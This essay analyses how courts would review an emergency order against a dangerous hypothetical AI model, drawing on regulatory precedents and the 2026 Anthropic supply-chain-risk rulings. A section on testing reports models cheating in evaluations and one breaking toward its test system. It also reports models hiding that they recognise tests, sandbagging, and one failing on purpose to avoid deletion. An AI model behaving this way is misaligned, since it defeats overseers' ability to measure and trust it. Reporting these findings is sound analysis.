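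In *Newsom v. Trump*, a trial judge in San Francisco found in June 2025 that protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles met none of the conditions. A week later, an appeals court let the deployment continue. The government had relied on *Martin v. Mott* to argue that no court could review the president's decision. The appeals judges rejected that argument but asked only whether the decision was a plausible assessment within a "range of honest judgment." They thought it was, because protesters had thrown concrete and bottles at federal officers and used dumpsters as a battering ram against a federal building.

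The government sometimes lost even under this lenient test. In October 2025, a trial judge in Portland, Oregon, found the president's claims about protests there "simply untethered to the facts," although appeals judges were divided over the ruling. In Chicago, a trial judge did not believe officials' sworn accounts of the protests. The appeals court gave the president's view substantial weight but still barred the deployment, because federal buildings had stayed open and immigration arrests had continued.

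The Chicago case reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Illinois*. In December 2025 the Court refused, with three justices dissenting, to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued. It reasoned that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. On that reading, the president must be unable to execute the laws even with the military, and the government had not shown that the law allowed the military to execute the laws in Illinois. The Court did not settle how much deference the president's account of the protests deserved. The ruling was preliminary, but it is another example of judges deciding what a condition means before they consider whether the facts meet it.

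Judges could check the government's account in these cases because much of the evidence was public. For example, anyone could see whether a federal building was open. A judge reviewing the order against Model M would mostly have test results that the government had produced, and perhaps intelligence that the developer could not see. The judge would therefore be less likely to call the finding untethered to the facts, unless the test logs contradicted it.

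### Model M as an emergency

How closely a judge would examine the finding about Model M would depend mostly on what the statute requires before the government can act:

| Condition for using the power | Existing example | Likely review for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| The president declares an emergency | National Emergencies Act | Almost none |
| There is an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | IEEPA | The judge would probably examine the finding, but with strong deference |
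| An official determines that an emergency exists | Section 202(c) | The judge would define "emergency" and compare the Secretary's reasons with the definition |
| A stated condition is true | National Guard statute | The judge would check the facts, giving weight to the government's account |
| None; no emergency is necessary | Export Control Reform Act | The developer's argument would not apply |

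The statute in the last row may matter most in practice, because the Commerce Department chose it in June 2026. A Secretary who limited the 90-day order to foreign users could choose it too.

If the Secretary did need an emergency, the absence of a victim would not decide the case, because IEEPA refers to a "threat" and the D.C. Circuit asked about a "risk," and both words cover harm that has not happened yet. A bigger problem for the government is that six successes in ten runs show only what Model M can do in a simulation. They do not show that anyone is likely to use it against a real grid, or could get past the developer's safeguards. If the Secretary cited only the score, a judge could accept every number and still hold that the order described a powerful tool and not an emergency. The Secretary would be much safer if the order also explained who might misuse the model and why the government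 had to act before the developer could fix the problem.

The comparison with other models would help the government at first. If the best public model succeeds once in ten attempts, Model M looks unusual. As competitors caught up, the Secretary would find it harder to call Model M unusual with each renewal of the order. The government could still argue, as Taranto did about trade, that a common problem can become an extraordinary one. But it would then have to explain why it was suspending only one of the models that caused the problem.

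The shutdown would pass even the strict test for "deal with," at least for foreign users, because customers who cannot reach the model cannot use it to attack anything. The developer might argue that hackers would switch to another model, but that objection concerns the order's effectiveness, which the U.S. Court of International Trade declined to judge. The argument would fit better in an APA claim that the Secretary had ignored an important part of the problem. Under IEEPA, the government would also have to connect American customers to the foreign threat, perhaps by showing that foreign hackers could use stolen or borrowed American accounts.

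The order would be more vulnerable if the Secretary used it to bargain. An offer to lift it once the developer repaired the safeguards that Model M's attackers would have to defeat would at least deal directly with the declared threat. If the Secretary instead demanded that the developer agree to let the government test all its future models, the order would look more like the tariffs on Canada. Anthropic's June 2026 commitments included both kinds of condition, and no court considered whether the government could use export controls to obtain them.

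## How courts review scientific predictions of danger

Government testers saw Model M attack a simulated power grid, and from this the Secretary predicted that it could damage a real one. Courts defer most on predictions of this kind, and *Loper Bright* did not change that. The developer's lawyers would therefore be warier of contesting the prediction than its engineers, who would probably want to contest it first. Judges have still thrown out emergency findings of danger, including findings about asbestos and about a pesticide that may cause birth defects. They usually did so because the agency had ignored something important or claimed more than its own figures supported, and rarely because they thought it had the science wrong.

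### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had nowhere to store it permanently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had to consider the waste whenever it licensed a power plant. To avoid repeating the debate for every plant, the commission published a table of the environmental effects of making and disposing of a typical reactor's fuel. It told its licensing boards to assume that nothing would escape from a sealed permanent store.

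The commission admitted that it could not be sure, since water might get into the store. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the assumption because it kept the uncertainty from ever affecting a decision to license a plant. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It noted that the assumption served a limited purpose and was only one figure in a larger table. It also found that the commission had described the main uncertainties and explained why it thought the risk was small. The justices wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science" in its area of special expertise. Later courts often quote this passage.

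Neither a judge nor the commission could check how buried waste would behave in ten thousand years. But someone had to decide before the plants could open, and Congress had assigned that decision to the commission.

The Secretary would cite this case, and it should apply to predictions of danger as much as to predictions of safety. But the commission had worked on its table for five years, through several rounds of public proceedings, while the Secretary would have had a few days. Nobody could have tested the commission's prediction, whereas the government's testers could run Model M another 90 times, perhaps within a week. A judge has less reason to defer to a guess about something the agency could easily have measured.

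### The duty to explain

Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Court ruled against an agency's prediction in *State Farm*. The Department of Transportation had dropped a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach, and the department said it could no longer predict that the rule would make more people wear belts. The justices accepted that agencies must act under uncertainty, but five of them thought the department had not properly explained its doubts. It had not considered that an automatic belt works until someone detaches it, while a driver must remember to fasten an ordinary one.

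The Court applied the same duty strictly in *Ohio v. EPA*, one day before *Loper Bright*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written a plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state lines. It assumed that every upwind state would adopt measures up to the same cost limit, above which extra spending would achieve little. Lower courts then suspended the agency's rejection of 12 states' own plans, which kept those states out of the federal plan. Those 12 states accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions that EPA had planned to address, according to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog.

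Several remaining states and industry groups argued that EPA had never explained why the same measures would still make sense with so few states taking part. The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the challengers while the case continued. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA’s “Good Neighbor” Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's main point, that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule." The opinion repeated two tests from *State Farm*, which the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor also quotes. An agency must show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" and may not ignore "an important aspect of the problem." Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the dissenters, doubted that anyone had clearly raised the objection in time and thought EPA's method probably did not depend on how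 many states took part.

These rulings are compatible with *Baltimore Gas*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission won that case, although nobody could verify its prediction, because it had named the uncertainties and explained why it accepted them. EPA lost because of a gap in its explanation that its engineers could perhaps have filled in a page. Judges let an agency choose between plausible forecasts, but they want evidence that it made the choice and had a reason.

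In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit reviewed two limits on ozone, one to protect health and one to protect crops and other aspects of public welfare. The court upheld the health limit, although EPA's scientific advisers had recommended a stricter one. It sent the welfare limit back to EPA because the agency had never determined how much protection the public welfare required.

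### OSHA's emergency standards

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has been defending emergency findings in court since the 1970s. It can issue a standard without public comment if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The agency is then supposed to replace it with a permanent standard within six months. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) lists the 11 emergency standards that the agency had issued by then:

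| What happened | Number | Emergency standards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it | 3 | Asbestos (1971), vinyl chloride (1974), the pesticide DBCP (1977) |
| A court suspended or cancelled it | 5 | Farm pesticides (1973), diving (1976), benzene (1977), asbestos (1983), Covid-19 vaccination or testing (2021) |
| A court cancelled part of it | 1 | Fourteen carcinogens (1973) |
| A court let it take effect | 1 | Acrylonitrile (1978) |
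| OSHA withdrew it before a ruling | 1 | Covid-19 in health care (2021) |

OSHA therefore won outright in only one of eight challenges. The carcinogen standard is hard to classify because the Congressional Research Service reports that it survived for 12 of the 14 chemicals, but the judges in the 1984 asbestos case listed it among OSHA's failures. Bloomberg Government's *What Past Battles Mean for OSHA’s Covid Vaccine Plan*, which predates the vaccination standard, reported that one of six challenged standards had survived. That fits the table if the carcinogen standard counts as a loss and the unfinished health care case is left out.

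The tally probably makes emergency findings look weaker than they are. Employers are unlikely to challenge a standard they expect a court to uphold. In 1974, for example, OSHA acted within weeks of learning that vinyl chloride had killed workers, and nobody sued. The agency's statute also requires substantial evidence, which some courts consider stricter than the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test. The vaccination standard failed mainly because the Supreme Court doubted OSHA's legal authority, not its science.

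### Eighty lives in six months

The most instructive of the losses involved OSHA's 1983 asbestos standard, which lowered the legal limit from 2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air to 0.5. OSHA relied on a new analysis of 11 studies, covering about 53,000 workers, rather than on a new discovery. It estimated that six months under the lower limit would eventually save at least 80 lives. A federal appeals court nevertheless set the standard aside in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1984), in an opinion by Judge Jolly.

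The court found the figure of 80 unreliable. OSHA attributed 57 of the lives to drywall construction, but its own data showed that about three quarters of the workers in that industry already breathed air well below the new limit. Leaving those workers out reduced the total to about 40. The underlying studies had also followed people exposed for years, and scaling their results down to six months made an uncertain estimate even less certain.

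Even if the estimate of 80 lives was right, OSHA had not shown that it needed an emergency standard to save them. Most employers would have complied with the standard by making workers wear respirators, which existing rules already required in many dusty workplaces. OSHA worried that it could not enforce those rules in court. Jolly thought this worry hardly justified an emergency standard, the agency's most dramatic power.

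The judges rejected several arguments that the developer of Model M might make. They did not require OSHA to wait for deaths or to have new information. They accepted that 80 deaths could be a grave danger, and did not decide whether far fewer would have been enough. OSHA lost partly because it based its case on a number inconsistent with its own tables.

The court counted only the harm the standard would prevent during its six months in force. A judge who treated the 90-day order the same way would want some reason to think an attack was likely within that period, and a test score cannot provide one.

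### A diabetes drug and a pesticide

The government did much better with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. In July 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare suspended it as an "imminent hazard," the first time a Secretary had used that power on a drug. The order ended general sales within 90 days but kept a limited supply for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risk.

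Officials used data from manufacturers, foreign research and hospital reports to estimate that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. A committee of outside advisers had unanimously recommended withdrawing the drug, and Norway and Canada had already stopped selling it. The Food and Drug Administration had held a public hearing, where four of the later plaintiffs testified.

Seven doctors and six patients asked a court in Washington to block the suspension. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), Judge Corcoran refused. The plaintiffs argued that there was no crisis, since much of the data was old and specialists disagreed about it. Corcoran answered that a hazard can be imminent without being a crisis if serious harm is likely before the ordinary procedure could finish. He added that disagreement among respectable scientists does not make a decision arbitrary. The Secretary had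 considered stronger warning labels and explained why they would work too slowly. The Secretary also did not have to act against every equally dangerous drug at once.

This was only a preliminary ruling, and Corcoran assumed that the government's estimate was valid. He noted that the suspension would arguably be arbitrary if the plaintiffs later proved that the estimate had no foundation. Nevertheless, the government won with an estimate whose highest figure was fifteen times its lowest. The Secretary had disclosed the range, and even the lowest figure meant several deaths a month. OSHA, by contrast, had based its case on a single figure. The phenformin order also had the unanimous support of advisers and faced a more lenient standard of review, so the difference in candor cannot fully explain the different outcomes.

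An agency can be right about a danger and still lose in court, as EPA did over dinoseb, a pesticide that farmers had used for nearly forty years. In 1986 EPA received studies suggesting that dinoseb might cause birth defects and make men sterile, and that October it suspended the pesticide nationwide without a prior hearing. Growers in the Pacific Northwest sued, saying that they had no effective substitute and would lose $39.2 million of crops in a year. Judge Kozinski, writing for a federal appeals court in *Love v. Thomas* (1988), did not dispute the health evidence but ruled the suspension unlawful as applied to those growers.

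The statute required EPA to weigh a pesticide's economic benefits against its risks. The agency's staff had about two weeks to study nearly a hundred uses of dinoseb, and they started with the largest crops. An EPA economist testified that "we flat ran out of resources" at around peas and beans, and the staff never reached raspberries. Officials knew that weeds in the Northwest included black nightshade, whose poisonous berries are about the size of a pea, and that most alternatives to dinoseb controlled it poorly. They did not investigate how suspending dinoseb would affect the region.

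A real emergency might have excused this, but EPA's main reason for hurrying was the fall spraying of potatoes, which farmers had finished before the order was published. The Northwest growers would not spray until the following spring, and EPA could have suspended dinoseb crop by crop or region by region. Kozinski added that the ruling did not require the agency to study every regional economy before acting on an imminent threat to human health.

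EPA did not use the power again for decades, until it suspended the weedkiller DCPA in 2024. A bulletin from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*, treats the dinoseb case as a guide to how judges would review such an order.

### What six out of ten can prove

Suppose the administrative record for the 90-day order consists of a short report by the testers on the ten runs of each model, a memo by the Secretary's staff explaining why the simulated network resembles a real grid, and a letter from the developer disputing both.

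With only ten runs per model, luck could greatly affect the results. Model M completed six of its ten attempts, and by a standard calculation its true success rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 percent. The public model succeeded once, which gives a range from almost zero to 45 percent. If the testers had run each model 100 times and seen the same proportions, the ranges would be much narrower, about 50 to 70 percent for Model M and 5 to 18 percent for the public model.

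The evidence that Model M is better than the public model is reasonably good. If the two were equally capable and their 20 combined runs produced seven successes, Model M would get at least six of the seven only about 3 percent of the time. Counting equally large gaps in the public model's favor as well raises this to just under 6 percent, slightly above the 5 percent threshold many scientific journals use. The size of the advantage is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 75 percentage points.

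No court requires an agency's evidence to meet a scientific journal's threshold. The asbestos opinion repeated the Supreme Court's view that regulators don't need anything close to scientific certainty. The developer is therefore unlikely to win by arguing that ten is a small sample, provided that the Secretary has acknowledged this. The order would be more vulnerable to challenge if it claimed that Model M "succeeds 60 percent of the time," which would be the same kind of mistake as OSHA's estimate of 80 lives saved.

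The statistics also depend on how the testers chose what to report. If they tried 20 different simulated attacks, each with a 3 percent chance of producing such a gap by luck, they would find at least one gap almost half the time. A judge cannot rule out luck without knowing about the other tests.

The success rate may matter less than it seems, because an attacker can try again. Even at its lowest plausible success rate, Model M would succeed at least once in five attempts almost 80 percent of the time. That helps the Secretary, but the public model, at a success rate of one in ten, would also succeed at least once in 20 attempts almost 90 percent of the time. Which point matters more depends on whether a real grid operator would notice the failed attempts, so the Secretary's memo ought to address that question.

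### What the developer's experts would attack

More runs would not answer the objection that the simulation is weak. Ten runs on one network show how reliably Model M attacks that network, which might have no staff watching for intruders and no backup equipment. Courts usually let agencies rely on simplified models. But in 1994, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected EPA's use of a general air pollution model for one chemical because the agency had not shown a rational relationship between the model and how that chemical behaves. The Secretary's memo is therefore at least as important as the scores.

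Realistic tests carry their own risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test so that they would have an attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The developer cannot reasonably demand a trial on a live power grid, but it can ask what the testers left out for safety and whether that changed the result.

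Some successful runs may result from cheating. AISI, which had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, has found models cheating in tests of their abilities. In one cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. If Model M completed some of its six runs by exploiting a bug in the simulator, those runs would not show that it can attack a grid. The Secretary could reply that a model's ability to break into its own test is itself a reason for concern.

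Models can also infer that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports this problem in recent systems. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, gives figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Testers who search a model's answers for signs of suspicion will therefore miss most cases.

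The developer could argue from this finding that the test overstates the danger, since Model M may have attacked the network because it recognized a simulation, and might refuse to attack a real one. The Secretary could argue from the same finding that the test understates the danger, since a model that suspects a test may hide what it can do. In January 2026, the law firm CMS wrote in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* that AISI had found models could deliberately underperform when testers prompted them to, but had not seen them do it spontaneously. IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

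Neither argument settles much without further tests. The Secretary's is slightly better on the narrow question of ability, because a model can complete an attack only if it has the skills to carry it out, however it interprets the setting. The developer's is better on what Model M would do for an ordinary customer. Testing the model's behavior with customers requires other methods, such as those that *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents for checking whether models pursue the goals their developers intended.

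The experts would also ask how often people complete the same attack without Model M. If a skilled hacker succeeds nine times out of ten, Model M adds little for a hostile government that already employs such hackers, though it might help an amateur a great deal. The most useful test would give some amateurs Model M, others the public model and others no AI, and compare how far each group gets.

Secret methods are a more serious problem. In the asbestos case, OSHA first gave the court only the seven expert reviews it relied on. The challengers revealed that other reviews were unfavorable, and the judges insisted on reading them. The judges also wrote that they would give evidence more weight if it had survived public and scientific scrutiny. The Secretary has good reasons not to publish instructions for attacking a power grid, but could let the developer's experts examine the logs under a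 confidentiality order or have outside specialists review them.

The dinoseb case gives the developer another way to get its own tests before a judge. Kozinski allowed evidence from outside the administrative record in a challenge to an emergency order that EPA had issued without a hearing. The statute supported this exception, and the trial judge used the evidence only to check whether EPA had overlooked something. A developer could probably use such evidence to show that the Secretary ignored a flaw in the simulation, but not to ask the judge to decide whose test was better.

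Finally, the experts would say that substitutes are already available. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. For Model M, the Secretary can answer that the best public model succeeded one time in ten. That answer would be weaker if the testers had given the public model less time or poorer tools than Model M.

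### Which defects would decide the case

The older cases give a fair idea of which weaknesses a judge would leave to the experts and which could defeat the order:

| Weakness in the record | Likely treatment | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Only ten runs | Left to the experts, if the Secretary admits the uncertainty | Phenformin |
| Specialists disagree about what the test means | Left to the experts | Phenformin |
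| Model M may have suspected a test | Left to the experts, if the record discusses it | *Baltimore Gas* |
| Other dangerous models stay on the market | Usually the agency's choice | Phenformin |
| No explanation of how the simulation relates to a real grid | Probably fatal | The 1994 air pollution case |
| No answer to a serious objection in the developer's letter | Probably fatal | *Ohio v. EPA* |
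| A central figure that the test logs contradict | Probably fatal | Asbestos |
| No consideration of a milder measure, such as limiting Model M to vetted customers | Probably fatal | *State Farm*, asbestos |
| No study of the harm to customers | Fatal if the statute requires weighing costs, unless there was truly no time | Dinoseb |

Most of the fatal defects are failures to explain, which a competent official could fix in a few days without running another test. The Secretary's staff could state the range of uncertainty, answer the developer's letter point by point, and explain why vetted access or repaired safeguards would not be enough. If they cannot explain why those measures would fall short, the order is probably too broad.

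The letter is therefore more valuable than the developer's experts might expect. A judge who could not choose between two teams of computer scientists can still see that the developer asked whether the simulated grid had any defenders and that the Secretary did not reply. Developers should raise specific objections before the Secretary issues the order, if they get the chance, because Barrett's dissent in *Ohio v. EPA* shows that some justices will readily disregard a point that nobody clearly raised in time.

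All this assumes that the court can apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. If the Secretary acted under the export statute, which bars ordinary APA review, even an unexplained order might survive.

A developer that wins because the agency failed to explain its decision adequately may also gain only a short delay, since the agency can usually try again with a better record. EPA cancelled dinoseb's registrations in June 1988, after completing the full procedure, and the same appeals court upheld that decision.

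## Two rulings on whether Claude is a supply chain risk

In 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's finding that relying on Anthropic's AI model, Claude, could endanger national security. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had made two supply chain risk designations, each under a different procurement statute. Such a designation lets a department exclude a supplier from its information systems on security grounds. A trial judge in San Francisco set one designation aside in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

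### From a contract dispute to two designations

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for work such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

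In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. Amodei exchanged contract drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if they could not agree.

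On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

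The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael completed on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party." As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's contract terms, its statements to the press, and an occasion when its leadership questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Anthropic received notice on March 4 but did not see the factual basis until after it sued.

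### The two definitions

Both statutes let an agency head act against a "supply chain risk," but they define it differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
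| Intended effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
| What the statute protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Milder measures | The Secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The agency head must make the same finding |
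| Main procedural safeguard | An explanation to congressional committees | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Trial court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

A well-meaning supplier can count as "any person" but hardly as "an adversary." "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert," since a company can manipulate its own product openly. The last row shows why Anthropic had to bring two cases over one dispute.

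### Open refusal and secret sabotage

Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" over the military, and that this was enough to meet the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed. The verbs in that statute describe covert acts, and a supplier that states its restrictions in a contract is acting openly. A 2010 Senate report shows that Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements."

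In court the government had a better argument. It needed to show only that a supplier in a bitter dispute with its customer might resort to sabotage later, not that the contract terms were themselves sabotage. This worry is more reasonable for AI than for most products because nobody can inspect a model and see everything it will do. An angry supplier could train a flaw into the next version that testers would miss. On this view, the customer has to rely on trust in the supplier for whatever tests cannot rule out.

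Lin accepted that AI models are opaque but thought this argument would apply to many other suppliers too. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and many companies that sell software to the Pentagon could try to hide something in an update. Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and publicly criticized the Pentagon's position. Lin could not see how either made secret sabotage likely, especially after months of cordial negotiations.

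The government also argued that the court's review should be "most deferential," much as the Supreme Court had said in *Baltimore Gas*, because predicting supply chain risk was within the Pentagon's special expertise. Lin did not reject that standard, but concluded that the designation failed "even according maximum deference" because the Pentagon had no articulable reason to suspect a covert act. Lin thought the Pentagon, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Baltimore Gas*, had not explained its prediction at all.

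### What was missing from the record

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered. Hegseth's documents repeated the statute's words without discussing any alternative, and the six letters to congressional committees were identical. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The government told Lin that Anthropic could still have been a subcontractor if the Pentagon had done that. Lin replied that Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or debarred.

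The wrong official had also assessed the risk. Pentagon regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it, while he was still negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had moved AI assessments to the research office, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulation. The government called these errors harmless. Lin declined to assume they were, because better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

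The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off "before or during a military operation." Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions, and government lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

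Together with the hurried timetable, this led Lin to conclude that the security rationale was probably a pretext. The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and that Commerce officials had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court thought that the statute allowed the question and that Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask it, but still ruled against the government because agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions" and Ross's seemed contrived.

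Officials may lawfully favor an outcome before they study it. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an agency's decision even though the agency had preferred that result beforehand, partly because officials spent six weeks reconsidering the question. In this case, Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael finished the memo the next working day, and Hegseth signed the day after that. The only earlier supporting document was a vendor's due diligence report, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later described.

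Lin found more support for pretext in an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government could fairly answer that a customer may distrust a supplier under the current terms and still hope for better ones. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, a new contract would not have removed the danger. The email was not part of the administrative record, but Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith. Lin did not need it to reach the result.

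Lin also set aside Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban, but argued that a social media post with no legal basis could not be final agency action. Lin thought this argument would protect the most clearly unlawful orders from review. Hegseth had written that the ban took effect immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to other companies.

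Anthropic won on free speech and fair procedure. Citing *Dalton v. Specter*, Lin rejected its separate claim that the president had acted wholly without legal power in telling agencies to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit on an honest supplier

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers. He emphasized that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

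Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, explains that the majority read section 4713 to cover any person who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas therefore did not have to find that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

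This reading also answered Anthropic's best factual point, that it has no remote "kill switch." Anthropic still shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," so it has to keep accepting new models from Anthropic to stay current.

Customers also cannot predict every request Claude might refuse, because of how Anthropic trains it. Some limits are specific, such as the one on making biological weapons. But Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution," a set of general principles that include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

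The majority was much less demanding than Lin about alternatives. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. The court also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, received a response, and refused on June 3 to reconsider, so the majority saw no harm in Anthropic not having been heard sooner. The court rejected the company's constitutional claims too.

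On deference, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority," because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Katsas and Rao had asked at the May hearing whether a court could legally second-guess Hegseth.

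The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It argued that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. This argument is serious because a soldier whose software doesn't carry out an instruction during a battle has little reason to care whether the supplier acted from malice or principle.

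The argument is weak where it infers a risk in the model from the terms of a contract. The two restrictions in dispute existed only in Anthropic's usage policy, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude also had built-in limits, but the main example in Lin's order is weak evidence of danger. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The military episode is also unclear, because the record before Lin did not show what the Anthropic executive had questioned, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Katsas could reply that an agency need not wait for a failure in combat, and that a company that refused to give up two contractual limits might one day build them into its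 model.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the other terms in the same list, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and thought it covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. According to Bot Mutiny, she concluded that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

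Henderson also argued that whichever company replaces Anthropic will know that the Secretary may designate it a national security threat if it rejects the Secretary's terms. The dissent took this as a sign that the majority had read the statute too broadly, since Congress would hardly have given a department such power in ordinary contract negotiations without saying so.

Both readings are defensible. In the majority's favor, Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list but not before "manipulate." It also wrote "any person" in 2018, although it could have copied "an adversary" from the earlier law. In Henderson's favor, people seldom say that a company manipulates its own product by designing it. If design counted as manipulation, almost every software supplier would meet the definition, because almost all of them decide what their products will refuse to do. Only the statute's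 other conditions would then limit the power, and the majority did not apply them very strictly.

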